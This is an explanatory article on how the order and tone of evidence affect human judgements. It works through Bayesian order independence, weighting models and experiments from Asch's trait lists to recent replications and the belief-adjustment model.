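# Primacy, recency and negativity effects: how the order and tone of evidence change judgements

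## What does it mean for the order of evidence to change a judgement?

People usually judge a person, a product or a claim from several pieces of evidence that arrive one after another, some favourable and some not. Researchers who study order effects ask whether the same evidence in a different order would lead to a different judgement. Research on negativity effects asks whether an unfavourable piece of evidence changes the judgement more than an equally strong favourable one. Psychologists have run experiments on order since at least the 1940s, and economists, neuroscientists and legal researchers now run them too.

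The best-known demonstration used a list of six words. Asch (1946), in *Forming Impressions of Personality*, read 34 people a description of a person: intelligent, industrious, impulsive, critical, stubborn, envious. Another 24 people heard the same words in reverse order. Those who heard "intelligent" first mostly pictured an able person whose shortcomings did not overshadow his merits. Most of those who heard "envious" first pictured a "problem", a man whose difficulties held his abilities back. Asch then read 24 new people the envious-first list, followed immediately by the intelligent-first list. Fourteen said their impression changed and ten said it did not. *Forming impressions of personality*, in FORRT's replication catalogue, lists a later study that also found a primacy effect, though a small one.

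### Terms

The *target* is the person, product, claim or hypothesis being judged. An *item* is a single piece of evidence about the target, such as a trait word, a review or a testimony. An item's *valence* is whether it is favourable or unfavourable to the target.

An *order effect* is a difference in the final judgement that comes only from presenting the same items in another order. It is a *primacy effect* if earlier items weigh more than later ones, and a *recency effect* if later items weigh more. Asch's listeners showed primacy, since they judged the man more favourably when the favourable traits came first. A *negativity effect* occurs when unfavourable items weigh more than equally strong favourable ones, wherever they appear in the sequence. None of these terms implies a mistake. Order can be relevant, for instance when the person or thing being judged is changing, and "bias" is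 the right word only once someone has shown an error.

Memory researchers instead use "primacy" and "recency" to mean the tendency to recall the first and last words of a list better than the middle ones. These memory effects need not accompany order effects on judgement, because people can hold a firm opinion of a target without being able to recite the items behind it. Ballot order, where the candidate at the top of the paper may gain a few votes, is also a separate subject because it concerns the order of rival options rather than the order of evidence about one target.

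### Why order cancels out under Bayes' rule

To tell whether order has changed a judgement, we need a benchmark for what the judgement would be without an order effect. The usual benchmark is Bayes' rule, the formula in probability theory for revising a belief in light of evidence. The rule is easiest to follow in odds, which are the probability that a hypothesis is true divided by the probability that it is false. A probability of 50% is odds of 1, and 80% is odds of 4.

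Each item has a likelihood ratio: the probability of meeting that item if the hypothesis is true, divided by the probability of meeting it if the hypothesis is false. A ratio of 2 means that the item is twice as likely to turn up if the hypothesis is true. A ratio of 1 means that the item is useless. The further the ratio lies from 1, in either direction, the greater the item's *diagnosticity*, its power to separate the hypothesis from its rivals. Updating is then one multiplication per item:

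new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

After *n* items with ratios r₁ to rₙ, the result is

final odds = starting odds × r₁ × r₂ × … × rₙ

and a product comes out the same whatever the order of its factors. This is *order independence*, the property that the same evidence leads to the same final belief in whatever order it arrives.

The argument needs each ratio to stay put when its item moves to another place. That holds if the items are independent given the truth, meaning that once you know whether the hypothesis is true, one item tells you nothing more about whether you will meet another. Two buyers who each tested a kettle at home come close to this. If one of them merely copied the other's review, they do not: whichever review you read second adds almost nothing, so an item's ratio now depends on what came before it. (A careful reader would still end in the same place after both reviews.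 But it is no longer possible to give each review one fixed strength and multiply.)

Experimenters like card games because they meet the condition exactly. Sarnoff (2025), in *The Structure of Sequential Updating*, showed people two decks of ten cards, one mostly blue and one mostly orange. A spinning wheel picked a deck, and the participants then saw four cards from it, one at a time, with each card going back into the deck. In one version, the blue deck had six blue cards and the orange deck had four. A blue card multiplies the odds of the blue deck by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, and an orange card divides them by 1.5. Three blue cards and one orange card, in any order, leave odds of 1.5², or 2.25, which is a probability of 69%. The participants' estimates, averaged over three such orders, came to 68.7%. The individual estimates show why this close match is not quite evidence of order independence.

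### Four items, several ways to weigh them

A smaller example shows how order effects and negativity effects differ. Someone starts with even odds that a product is good. Two favourable items of evidence each double the odds, and two unfavourable items each halve them. If the favourable items come first, the probability goes from 50% to 67%, 80%, 67% and back to 50%. If the unfavourable items come first, it goes from 50% to 33%, 20%, 33% and back to 50%. Every other order of the four items also ends at 50%.

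Logarithms make the rule easier to vary, because they turn multiplication into addition. In logarithms to base 2, even odds are 0, a favourable item adds 1, and an unfavourable item subtracts 1.

Now suppose that old evidence fades, so that at each step the person multiplies the existing belief by 0.8 before adding the new item. With the favourable items first, the belief goes to 1, then to 0.8 × 1 + 1 = 1.8, then to 0.8 × 1.8 − 1 = 0.44, and finally to 0.8 × 0.44 − 1 = −0.648. That is odds of about 0.64, or 39%. With the unfavourable items first, all the signs flip and the result is 61%. The person has in effect given the four items weights of 0.512, 0.64, 0.8 and 1, which produces recency, a lean towards the evidence that came last.

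Reversing the weights, so that the four items count 1, 0.8, 0.64 and 0.512, swaps the results. The favourable-first order now ends at 61% and the unfavourable-first order at 39%, which is a primacy effect.

A person can give extra weight to bad news without showing any order effect. Suppose every item keeps its full weight wherever it appears, but each unfavourable item counts 1.5 times in log-odds. The total is then 1 + 1 − 1.5 − 1.5 = −1, which is odds of one half, or 33%, in both orders.

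Recency and negativity effects can also occur together. If a person discounts old evidence by 0.8 and counts unfavourable items 1.5 times, their judgement ends at 25% when the favourable items come first and at 51% when the unfavourable items do.

| How the person weighs the four items | Favourable first | Unfavourable first |
|---|---|---|
| Bayes' rule | 50% | 50% |
| Old evidence discounted by 0.8 at each step | 39% | 61% |
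| Weights of 1, 0.8, 0.64 and 0.512 | 61% | 39% |
| Unfavourable items count 1.5 times | 33% | 33% |
| Discount of 0.8, and unfavourable items count 1.5 times | 25% | 51% |

An experimenter who ran only the favourable-first order and got 25% could not tell how much of the drop came from recency and how much from negativity. If the experimenter runs both orders, the difference between the two results shows the order effect, and if their average is lower than it should be, that suggests negativity. The inference about negativity holds only if the good and bad items were equally strong, which is hard to arrange outside a card game.

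The discount rule is more than a toy. Ashinoff, Buck and colleagues (2022), in *The effects of base rate neglect on sequential belief updating*, fitted a rule of the same form to people who had to guess which of two boxes, one mostly blue beads and one mostly green, was the source of eight beads. The participants gave a fresh estimate after each bead. In the fitted rule,

new log-odds = w₁ × old log-odds + w₂ × log of the likelihood ratio

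where w₁ does the job of the 0.8 above. Among 151 people in the first study, w₁ tended to lie below 1, which produces recency, but it varied a good deal from person to person. For about 93% of them it was above roughly 0.75, so 0.8 is a heavy discount by the standard of real participants. Some people had a w₁ greater than 1. In them old evidence grows instead of fading, and the rule produces primacy. A factor of 1.25, for example, gives four items weights in just the proportions of the primacy row in the table.

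Any rule of this kind assumes that the current belief is all a person carries forward, so someone at 70% would react to the next card in the same way however they had reached 70%. Sarnoff tested this assumption by also giving participants a ready-made starting probability and a single card. Even people who showed no order effect ended up more confident after seeing a sequence of cards than after updating once from the same probability. The gap was 13 percentage points after three blue cards and a final orange one. The discount rule therefore describes the direction of an order effect well enough, but probably not how people actually update their beliefs.

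### Reversing the sequence

Asch's experiment uses a *reversal design*, in which one group gets a sequence and another gets the same sequence backwards. If people are assigned to the groups at random, a difference in the final judgements can only come from order.

The design works for many kinds of evidence. Rottman and Zhang (2025), in *Learning about causal relations that change over time*, describe its usual form in research on cause and effect. A cause, such as a medicine, makes an effect more likely during the first half of the trials and less likely during the second half, so that it has no influence overall. Participants who conclude that the medicine produces the effect have given more weight to the early trials, while those who conclude that it prevents the effect have given more weight to the late ones. The difference in weight is typically slight, they add, so people are unlikely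 to be ignoring or forgetting half of what they saw. Ashinoff and colleagues used a version in which each participant sees both sequences of a mirror-image pair, scattered among other sequences.

The weakness of a reversal design is that it measures only the net difference between two orders. Suppose the four items are weighted 0.5, 1, 1 and 0.5 by position, so that the middle counts double. Favourable-first comes to 0.5 + 1 − 1 − 0.5 = 0, and so does unfavourable-first. Both groups end at 50%, and the experimenter reports no order effect. But the order good, bad, bad, good totals −1 and gives a verdict of 33%, while bad, good, good, bad gives 67%. Order matters a lot to this person, but reversal cannot reveal it because each of these last two sequences reads the same backwards. Reversal also misses the effect of order if the two ends weigh more than the middle, because primacy and recency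 are both present and cancel.

### Estimating a weight for every position

A *position weight* is how much an item at a given position in the sequence moves the final judgement. Researchers need many sequences, not just two, to estimate the weight of every position.

Four items that can each be good or bad form 16 possible sequences, and *How Children Form and Update Beliefs from an Evidence Series* (Schlottmann, 2018) used all of them. Children aged about six and nine judged how nice a child in a story had been all year from four of Santa's monthly record cards, or how much treasure a city held from what lay in four of its streets. The weight of the third position is the average judgement over all sequences with a good item in third place, minus the average over all sequences with a bad item there. The other three items take every combination equally often in both averages, so their effects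 cancel.

For longer sequences the tool is regression. Keung, Hagen and Wilson (2020), in *A divisive model of evidence accumulation explains uneven weighting of evidence*, played 133 people bursts of 20 clicks, each in the left or the right ear, and after every one-second burst asked which ear had received more. Each person did this about 750 times in an hour. The researchers then fitted

log-odds of answering "left" = b₁c₁ + b₂c₂ + … + b₂₀c₂₀ + bias

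where c₁ is +1 if the opening click was on the left and −1 if it was on the right, and so on for the rest. The b's are the position weights. Somebody who simply counted would have twenty equal ones. Most people did not. The commonest pattern, in 53% of them, was heavier weight on the middle of the burst than on either end. Another 31% showed primacy, 12% had roughly flat weights and only 4% showed recency. Uneven weighting accounted for around 27% of all the errors. A reversal design would have caught whatever lopsidedness there was in the middle-heavy group and missed the hump itself.

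Experimenters can also change the evidence directly instead of relying on regression. In *Non-monotonic Temporal-Weighting Indicates a Dynamically Modulated Evidence-Integration Mechanism*, observers compared two brightness levels while the experimenters shifted the signal towards or away from the right answer during one short window and measured how much accuracy changed. This method and a regression led to the same conclusions. Across trials of different lengths, the first window influenced judgements more than the second and third, and no other pair of windows differed reliably.

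Estimating position weights takes hundreds of trials per person, or many people, so researchers tend to use clicks, beads and cards, which are easier to repeat than long material such as murder trials. Weights from such simple material may not carry over to reviews or testimony.

Most estimates also assume that the items add up, so that swapping a good item for a bad one in third place lowers the final judgement by the same amount whatever the other items are. Schlottmann tested this assumption, and it held up well when the children gave judgements card by card, where only 2 of 64 tests for interaction between positions were significant. It may fail for single final judgements, where 3 of 6 tests were significant in one extra group of nine-year-olds.

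An item can also have more impact when it differs sharply from the belief held just before it, which is called a *contrast effect*. When Schlottmann's children judged card by card, they mostly adjusted more to a card that clashed with the earlier ones. This is consistent with the additive rule. Suppose that each new judgement is an average, with three quarters of the weight on the old judgement and one quarter on the new card, and that a bad card counts as 0 and a good one as 100. A bad card then lowers a judgement of 80 by 20 points but a judgement of 40 by only 10. The difference between the judgement after a good card and the judgement after a bad one is 25 points in both cases, so the position weight stays the same.

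Researchers sometimes reduce the weights to a single slope, which is negative for primacy and positive for recency. The slope makes it easy to compare people, but it cannot show when evidence in the middle has the most weight. *A confirmation bias in perceptual decision-making due to hierarchical approximate inference* reports such slopes for twelve observers in two versions of a visual task. When the version changed, all twelve shifted from primacy towards flat weights or recency, and the shift was statistically reliable for nine of them individually. The same people did both versions, so a position weight describes a person in a particular task.

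### When the average describes nobody

Suppose half of a group discounts old evidence by 0.8 and the other half uses the opposite weights. The order of the four items changes each person's verdict, but the group's average verdict is 50% in both orders.

Sarnoff's card players are a real example of something similar. On average, their estimates were about 10 percentage points lower when the orange card came last than when it came earlier, which is a modest recency effect. But 33 of the 47 participants in that version showed no order effect. The other 14 lowered their estimates by 38 points on average, and they often ended up favouring the wrong deck after seeing three blue cards out of four. The 68.7% given earlier was an average over both groups and all three orders.

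Sarnoff could tell how order affected each participant only because each one saw the same cards in several orders. In Asch's main comparison, each person heard only one list, so we can't tell which listeners would have judged differently if they had heard the other list.

Differences between people in how they weight early and recent evidence can be quite stable. In *People display consistent recency and primacy effects in behavior and neural activity* (Yoo, Bahg and colleagues, 2025), participants watched 30 pairs of pictures and kept moving a slider to show which side was better on average so far. In some blocks "better" meant more white squares in a grid, and in others it meant tastier snacks. In both tasks 34 of the 38 people put more weight on recent pairs than on early ones, and those who did so most strongly in one task tended to do so in the other (a correlation of 0.66).

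Nearly nine in ten people in the slider study showed recency, compared with 5 of 133 in the click study. The two tasks differ in speed, material and many other ways, so no single cause stands out. One difference is that people gave judgements continuously with the slider, but gave only one answer, at the end, in the click study.

### Judging after every item or only at the end

In a *step-by-step judgement*, people state a judgement after each item of evidence, while in an *end-of-sequence judgement* they state only one, after all the items. The same evidence can produce an order effect under one procedure and none under the other.

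In *Speak Last and Step-by-Step*, Qiao and Lagnado (2025) gave 159 people a criminal case with four pieces of prosecution evidence and four of defence evidence. Among those who judged after every piece, the average probability of guilt was 67% if the prosecution evidence came last and 48% if the defence evidence did. Among those who read each set of four as a whole, the order made no reliable difference. This second group also gave a judgement between the two sets, so the procedure was not purely end-of-sequence, but that one interruption was evidently not enough to produce a recency effect.

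Schlottmann's children did the same within a single session. They showed strong recency when they judged after each card, but weighted the cards roughly equally when they saw the same sequences again and gave one answer at the end. Practice does not explain the difference, because another group of nine-year-olds did the two tasks in the opposite order with much the same result. Forgetting does not explain it well either. If the children had relied on the last card because they had forgotten the earlier ones, their single answers should also have shown recency.

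A researcher who collects only step-by-step judgements cannot be sure that people would revise their views in the same way unprompted, because each question encourages them to adjust to the latest piece of evidence. Outside the laboratory, few people are asked to give their judgement as a percentage after each review they read.

An end-of-sequence judgement doesn't show how the person reached it. The person may have silently revised an opinion all along, or may have collected all the evidence and decided at the end, as some of Asch's ten unmoved listeners said they had done. An effect can also appear and disappear before anyone asks for a judgement. In Sarnoff's game, an orange card in third place pulled the average estimate 9 points below what the same three cards gave in other orders. After one more blue card the gap was only one point, so someone who asked only then would have missed the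 effect.

The effect of order also depends on the question people are asked. Rottman and Zhang describe an earlier experiment by Matute and colleagues in which participants who rated the strength of a cause roughly averaged everything they had seen, while those who predicted the effect relied more on recent trials. Yoo and colleagues also distinguish between judging the past and predicting the future. They point out that a team's late-season games predict its playoff results better than its early games do, but that this is no reason to give the late games more weight when judging how well the team has played so far.

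## Do first impressions of people weigh most?

Frederick Lund proposed a "Law of Primacy in Persuasion" in 1925, but research on first impressions of people goes back mainly to Asch's experiment with six traits. His listeners were college students, most of them women. Asch read the words about five seconds apart, then read the whole list again. Each listener wrote a short sketch of the person and then chose the better-fitting word from each of 18 pairs of opposites, such as generous and ungenerous.

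The order affected both how favourable the sketches were and how listeners understood the words. They tended to interpret the ambiguous words in the middle, such as "impulsive" and "critical", to suit whichever words came first. One person who heard "intelligent" first supposed that the man was stubborn because he knew what he was talking about. Another, who heard "envious" first, thought he was probably maladjusted. The check-list choices showed the same pattern as the sketches. Asch thought a word's position mattered less than how its content related to the words after it.

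Asch also ran a version with seven traits, in which a single awkward one, "evasive", came either last or first. The description again tended to make a better impression when it began with "intelligent", but the difference was less clear. Some listeners who heard "evasive" last played it down or left it out, while for others it undid the whole impression.

This evidence is weak by current standards. The groups were small, Asch ran no statistical tests, and he never analysed the sketches systematically, as Nauts and colleagues (2014) point out in a replication paper.

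In that replication, Nauts and colleagues tested whether warmth shapes impressions more than competence does, a claim that many textbooks trace to Asch. The study found no "primacy-of-warmth effect", and FORRT's replication catalogue records it as a failed replication of Asch. "Primacy" here means importance, not position, so the result shouldn't be mistaken for a failure of the order effect. The 1,023 participants each read one of seven trait lists, and nobody read a list in reverse order. Among the 159 people whose list contained both "warm" and "intelligent", about 20% ranked "warm" as the most important trait, while 55% chose "intelligent". "Intelligent" was also the first word on that list, which may have helped it, but we can't tell without a reversed list.

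### Two descriptions of one man

In the 1950s the psychologist Abraham Luchins replaced the list of words with two passages about a man called Jim. Jim acted like an introvert in one and like an extravert in the other, and readers got the passages in either order. Luchins then looked for ways to weaken first impressions, as Nykon (1983) recounts in *Self-schemata and the Primacy Effect*. When readers filled in a questionnaire between the passages, the primacy effect disappeared and the second passage weighed more.

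The readers' comments make this result hard to interpret. Many who had filled in the questionnaire said that the passages could not be about the same person, and some concluded that there were "two distinct Jims". Readers who read both passages without a break had little trouble combining them. Those who believed they had read about two men may simply have described the second one in their final answers.

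Asch had similarly found that people had more trouble forming a single impression when they first thought the traits belonged to two people. He told 52 people that "intelligent, industrious, impulsive" described one person and "critical, stubborn, envious" described another, then revealed that all six words described the same man. Thirty-two of them found it difficult to form a single impression, mostly because the two halves seemed contradictory. Among 24 people who heard the six words as one list, nine reported difficulty and only two mentioned a contradiction.

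Nykon takes the "two Jims" as further evidence that primacy is strong, since it failed only when readers lost the sense of a single person. That seems to overstate its strength. If one questionnaire is enough to produce the opposite effect, primacy depends on people receiving the evidence without interruption, and most of us get to know other people with long interruptions.

The content of the evidence can also matter more than its order. In *Content and Order in the Formation of Impressions*, participants read two-part stories about three characters and rated them at the end, and some also gave a rating after the first part. For two of the characters, one episode influenced the final impression whether it came first or second. Where neither episode dominated, the first part weighed more if readers gave only the final rating, and the earlier rating strengthened recency.

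Primacy also does not appear in everyone. Nykon asked 244 women to describe themselves, then played them recorded descriptions of three people. Order affected the impressions formed by 59 women who did not see themselves as particularly introverted or extraverted. It had no detectable effect on 73 women who described themselves consistently and strongly as one or the other. The recorded descriptions were about introversion and extraversion, so these 73 women were judging others on a quality central to how they saw themselves.

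### Attending to every word

Norman Anderson, a psychologist who studied how people combine pieces of information, helped make Asch's demonstration a routine measurement in the 1960s. Hendrick and Costantini (1970) describe the usual procedure in *Number averaging behavior*. The experimenter reads out several sets of six or eight adjectives, and the listener gives a numerical rating to the person each set describes. Ratings are usually higher when the desirable adjectives come first. Anderson got a similar result with the names of foods.

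But this primacy effect was fragile. Later adjectives weighed more if participants rated the person after every word, had to recall the words, or had to say each word aloud. All three tasks make it harder to stop paying attention to the later words. Saying a word aloud doesn't require anyone to state an opinion early, so repeated judgements are not the only thing that can reverse the effect. Hendrick and Costantini concluded that primacy may be the general rule only when people just listen and give one rating at the end.

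Other trait-list experiments fit this pattern. In *Sequential effects in impression formation with binary intermittent responding* (1969), 100 students said after each adjective whether they liked or disliked the person. The researchers used all 20 possible orders of three favourable and three unfavourable adjectives and found that later adjectives weighed more. In *Impression formation as a function of source credibility and order of presentation*, Rosenbaum attributed the adjectives to sources with different occupations and found the same effect.

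Primacy also occurs in judgements of numbers. Hendrick and Costantini read sets of six numbers to 17 students, one number every two seconds, and asked for their impression of the average. Three numbers in each set were between 100 and 200 and three were between 5 and 50, and the true average was always 95.8. The students' mean guess was 101.7 when the high numbers came first and 85.1 when the low ones came first. Since the high numbers averaged about 165 and the low ones about 26, giving the first three numbers 56% of the weight and the last three 44% would produce this gap of 16.6. Anderson found strong recency instead when he had people estimate the average so far after every number.

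So the trait-list research showed that first impressions carry moderately more weight than later information under one procedure, not as a general rule.

### Larger samples

Modern replications have far more participants. Sullivan (2019), in *The Primacy Effect in Impression Formation*, ran five experiments with 2,882 people. Participants heard a short list of adjectives with the most positive one either first or last, as in "fun, witty, and vicious" and its reverse. Sullivan found a primacy effect but described it as small. The experiments tested whether the effect occurs because listeners assume that a speaker puts the most important word first, and it did not seem to depend on that assumption.

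*Matters Order* (2019) reports a strong primacy effect in three experiments with nearly 900 people. The experiments were preregistered, meaning that the researchers recorded their plans before analysing the data. The difference may come from these experiments' use of implicit measures, which infer liking from performance on another task instead of asking for an opinion. One of them, the implicit association test, times how quickly people sort words or pictures when one key is used for both the target and good things, and when one key is used for both the target and bad things. A primacy effect on tasks like this suggests that order affects more than the ratings people choose to give. The effects described as "small" and "strong" come from different experiments, so comparing them does not show that implicit impressions are more sensitive to order than stated ones.

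### Photographs of one face

Photographs resemble a real encounter more than adjectives do, because the same person can look better or worse from one picture to the next. Goller and colleagues (*Anchoring Effects in Facial Attractiveness*, 2018) showed people photos of a face in rising or falling order of attractiveness. People gave higher ratings when the order was falling, and order also affected dating decisions.

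The follow-up, *Anchoring has little effect when forming first impressions of facial attractiveness* (Kramer, Koca and colleagues, 2024), began from a flaw in this design. Before giving a rating, everyone saw an additional photo of middling attractiveness. In the falling order it came straight after the least attractive photo, so it may have looked better by contrast. Goller and colleagues had tried to rule this out by having another group rate the person after every photo. But Kramer and colleagues point out that after the sixth photo, when participants in both orders had seen the same six pictures, those ratings were higher in the rising order (4.88) than in the falling order (3.91). That looks like recency, although the participants may have been rating the photo in front of them rather than the person.

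Kramer and colleagues removed the additional photo and asked for one rating at the end. Their participants saw six photos of each of 27 celebrities who were little known in Britain. Among the 280 people in the main analysis, the average rating was 4.03 out of 7 for the falling order and 3.81 for the rising order. The difference of 0.22 points is a quarter of the standard deviation of participants' average ratings (d = 0.25). Goller and colleagues had found a difference of 0.42 points with only 38 people.

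The 0.22-point effect is about an eighth of what we would see if people went by the first photo alone, since the best and worst photos of the same person differed by 1.75 points on average. The effect looks bigger in terms of weight, because if the six photos were evenly spaced in attractiveness, the first three got about 60% of the weight and the last three about 40%. That split is slightly more lopsided than in the number experiment. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from just above zero to about 0.43 points.

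A second experiment adds weak evidence against a primacy effect. Another 307 people saw the same photos in random order, and their average rating of 3.96 did not differ reliably from the average for either sorted order (3.81 and 4.03). Kramer and colleagues count this as evidence against any practical effect, but a primacy effect would also put the random-order average between the other two.

Their other analysis is more persuasive. If the six photos are ranked from 1 for the most attractive to 6 for the least, the first three have an average rank of 2 in the falling order and 5 in the rising order. This shift of three places went with the difference of 0.22 points, or about 0.07 points per place. Random sequences should show a similar slope if early photos always weigh more, but the estimate there was below 0.01 points per place, with a standard error of 0.02. So early photos had extra weight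 only when attractiveness steadily rose or fell. Kramer and colleagues argue that people rarely meet anyone in such an order.

### Ten videos of one person

Wiedenroth, Wessels and Leising (2020), in *There is no primacy effect in interpersonal perception*, had 1,395 observers judge videos of the actual behaviour of 200 people, each in ten situations. According to Such Science's news article *New study questions whether first impressions matter as much as people think*, the people were filmed doing 20 tasks, such as singing a favourite song or planning a party for 50 guests. About seven observers judged each person. Each observer watched ten of the tasks in a random order and rated the person on 30 adjectives.

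The researchers expected a primacy effect and preregistered their analyses. They first ran an exploratory analysis of about 200 observers, then checked the result in further groups of about the same size. They found no primacy effect. Judgements from later situations were more closely associated with the overall impression than those from early ones, a pattern the researchers call an acquaintance effect.

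This is strong evidence that observers don't stick with the view they form after the first video, but much weaker evidence about how much weight each video had. To the extent that a judgement at the fifth video also takes in the first four, it reflects half of the evidence behind the overall impression. So it will resemble that impression more than the judgement at the first video does, even if all ten videos count equally.

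A simple model shows how far this can go. Suppose that the ten videos are independent of one another and equally variable, that each has a fixed weight, and that the overall impression is their weighted sum. The correlation between the running judgement after *k* videos and the overall impression is then

√(sum of the first *k* squared weights ÷ sum of all ten squared weights)

which can only rise as *k* grows.

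| Videos seen so far | Correlation if all videos weigh the same | Correlation if the first video counts double |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.32 | 0.55 |
| 3 | 0.55 | 0.68 |
| 5 | 0.71 | 0.78 |
| 7 | 0.84 | 0.88 |
| 9 | 0.95 | 0.96 |

The last column has a primacy effect built into it, yet the later judgements still match the overall impression more closely than the earlier ones. A rising association would count against primacy if observers judged every video entirely on its own, but the term "acquaintance effect" suggests that their judgements built on what they had already seen. Either way, the paper goes too far in stating, as quoted by Such Science, that it "conclusively showed that the primacy effect does not exist".

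### Why lists and behaviour may give different answers

One obvious difference is that six adjectives give much less information than a video of someone singing, which provides a voice, a face and a manner all at once. With so few details, the first two adjectives can settle what kind of person the rest seem to describe. Asch wrote that he was working with "weak, incipient impressions" and that his procedure was unlike following a real person's actions. By the tenth video, an observer who still relied on the first would be ignoring a lot of material.

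Videos of one person also give more similar impressions than the words on Asch's list. Somebody who is shy while singing is probably also rather shy while planning a party. If every video gives the same impression, reversing their order changes nothing, however unevenly the observer weighs them. Asch chose words that ran from good to bad so that order could matter. Random orders rarely create such a contrast. If five of the ten videos showed a person at their best, a random order would have only a 1 in 252 chance of putting all five first.

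Realism may not explain the whole difference between the results, because the studies also differ in when people gave their judgements. Wiedenroth and colleagues collected a judgement for each situation, and with trait lists, a rating after every item tends to produce recency. They also measured an association between earlier and later judgements, whereas Sullivan compared two orders of the same words.

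Some experiments with behaviour did find primacy. Nykon describes work from 1968 in which Jones and colleagues had participants watch an accomplice of the experimenters attempt a series of tasks, succeeding either mostly early or mostly late. Participants thought the accomplice more intelligent when the successes came early, and remembered the score as better than it was, although the early and late performances were about equally good. Luchins also described Jim by what he did rather than with a list of adjectives.

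Behaviour, unlike an adjective, happens at a particular time, so a person's latest behaviour may be a better guide to what they are like now. That would be a good reason to give it more weight. *Presentation and Chronological Order Effects in Memory and Judgments* separated the order in which participants read about events from the order in which the events happened. They read 12 episodes about a student's performance on a literature course, and the experiments found evidence of primacy in the order of reading.

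A better test of first impressions would use a reversal design, with clips of people whose behaviour varies. Half of each group would rate the person after every clip, and the other half only at the end. This would show whether the recency effect found with step-by-step ratings of adjectives also holds for people we can see and hear.

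## When does the latest evidence weigh most?

Lund based his 1925 "law of primacy" on experiments in which college students read the case for one side of a controversial question and then the case for the other. Whichever side came first had more influence on their final opinions. But Harvey Cromwell reported in 1950 that the second of two opposing speeches had the advantage, and when Carl Hovland and Wallace Mandell repeated Lund's experiment in 1957, they found no general primacy effect.

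Norman Miller and Donald Campbell showed in 1959 that both results could be right, depending on timing. Participants received the record of a lawsuit for damages, edited so that each side's material came in a single block. Some people got the second block straight after the first, and others got it a week later. Miller and Campbell then asked for opinions either at once or after a further week.

| | Opinion given at once | Opinion given a week later |
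|---|---|---|
| Second side straight after the first | No reliable order effect | Primacy |
| Second side a week after the first | Recency | No reliable order effect |

Forgetting easily explains the recency result. If a message loses half its influence in a week, and the second side is presented a week after the first, the first side is at half strength when the second is at full strength. After another week the difference is smaller, because the first side is at a quarter of its original strength and the second is at half.

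Forgetting alone does not explain the primacy result, because when the two sides come back to back, they are almost equally old a week later and should have about equal influence. One account that fits all four cells is that the first message has a modest lasting advantage, and that forgetting is fast at first and then slows. When people give an opinion at once, the second message is fresh enough to hide the first one's advantage. A week later, both messages have faded about equally and the advantage shows. But this account assumes the primacy it is supposed to explain.

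### The belief-adjustment model

Delay was plainly not the only thing that mattered, since trait lists and card games produce both kinds of order effect within minutes. In 1992 Robin Hogarth and Hillel Einhorn published a model meant to predict which effect will occur in which task. In their belief-adjustment model, a belief is a number from 0 to 1, and each item changes it as follows:

new belief = old belief + weight × (item strength − reference point)

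The reference point separates good news from bad. It depends on how people encode the evidence, and Hogarth and Einhorn distinguish two ways. In *evaluation*, people treat an item as evidence for or against a hypothesis. Strengths run from −1 to +1 and the reference point is 0, so a favourable item is good news whatever the person already believes. In *estimation*, people treat an item as a position on a scale, as when a reviewer gives a film 6 out of 10. Strengths run from 0 to 1 and the reference point is the person's previous belief, so a 6 is good news to someone who expected a 4 and bad news to someone who expected an 8.

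The weight depends on the old belief and on whether the item is good or bad news:

weight for an unfavourable item = α × old belief

weight for a favourable item = β × (1 − old belief)

α and β, which both lie between 0 and 1, are the person's sensitivity to unfavourable and favourable evidence respectively. A person with a negativity effect has an α greater than β. The rest of each formula produces the contrast effect. A high belief can fall further than it can rise, so bad news moves it a lot and good news moves it only slightly. In *INFORMATION SEQUENCE, RESPONSE MODE AND ASSET VALUATION JUDGMENT*, Ibrahim and Shehata (1993) call this a "contrast or surprise effect" and point out that it could matter for financial decisions, where good and bad reports on the same asset often arrive one after another.

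For example, a person evaluates two items from a starting belief of 0.5, with full sensitivity to both kinds of evidence (α = β = 1). The favourable item has a strength of +0.5 and the unfavourable one −0.5. If the favourable item comes first, its weight is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 and the belief rises to 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. The unfavourable item then has a weight of 0.75, so the belief falls by 0.375 to 0.375. If the unfavourable item comes first, the belief falls to 0.25. The favourable item then has a weight of 0.75 and raises the belief to 0.625. Each item moves the belief by 0.25 when it comes first and by 0.375 when it comes second, which is a recency effect.

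The size of the effect follows a simple rule. Write *a* for α times the size of the unfavourable strength, and *b* for β times the favourable strength. An unfavourable item multiplies the belief by 1 − *a*, and a favourable item closes a fraction *b* of the distance to 1. Working through both orders from any starting belief and subtracting gives

(final belief, unfavourable first) − (final belief, favourable first) = *a* × *b*

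In the example, the final beliefs of 0.375 and 0.625 differ by 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. This difference doesn't depend on the starting belief. The product is never negative, so when people evaluate one good and one bad item step by step, the model can produce recency but not primacy.

| Sensitivity to bad news (α) and good news (β) | Favourable first | Unfavourable first | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| α = 1, β = 1 | 0.375 | 0.625 | 0.500 |
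| α = 1, β = 0.5 | 0.313 | 0.438 | 0.375 |
| α = 0.5, β = 1 | 0.563 | 0.688 | 0.625 |
| α = 0.5, β = 0.5 | 0.469 | 0.531 | 0.500 |

A difference between α and β shifts the average judgement across the two orders, just as a negativity effect does in the earlier log-odds examples. But in those examples a person could give bad news extra weight and show no order effect. Here the weight given to bad news also affects the size of the recency effect, because α is part of the product that sets it.

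The contrast effect can also be mistaken for a negativity effect. If someone is equally sensitive to good and bad evidence and starts with a belief of 0.75, the bad item lowers that belief by 0.375, but the good item would raise it by only 0.125. An experimenter who tested only people with this favourable opinion of the target would conclude that bad news counts three times as much as good. Testing people with a belief of 0.25 would give the opposite result. To measure α and β, an experimenter needs to know each person's belief before each item.

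### Evidence that all points one way

If both items are favourable, the model predicts no order effect under evaluation. Each item closes a fraction of the remaining distance to 1, so two items that close 20% and 50% leave 40% of the original distance in either order.

In estimation, by contrast, there can be a recency effect even when both reviews are better than the reader first expected. Suppose two reviews put a film at 0.6 and 0.9, and the reader starts at 0.5 with full sensitivity. Reading the 0.6 first raises the belief to 0.55, and the 0.9 then raises it to 0.71. Reading the 0.9 first raises the belief to 0.70, so the 0.6 is now worse than the reader expects and lowers it to 0.63. The effect grows as the reviews move apart. With scores of 0.1 and 0.9, the belief ends at 0.72 if the 0.9 comes last and at 0.28 if the 0.1 comes last.

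In *Order effects in belief updating with consistent and inconsistent evidence*, Tubbs, Gaeth and colleagues (1993) tested these predictions in evaluation tasks. They found recency when one item was favourable and the other unfavourable, and a stronger effect when the items were further apart in value, both as the model predicts. The recency effect also survived training meant to help participants understand the task and assess the evidence, so simple confusion is unlikely to be the cause.

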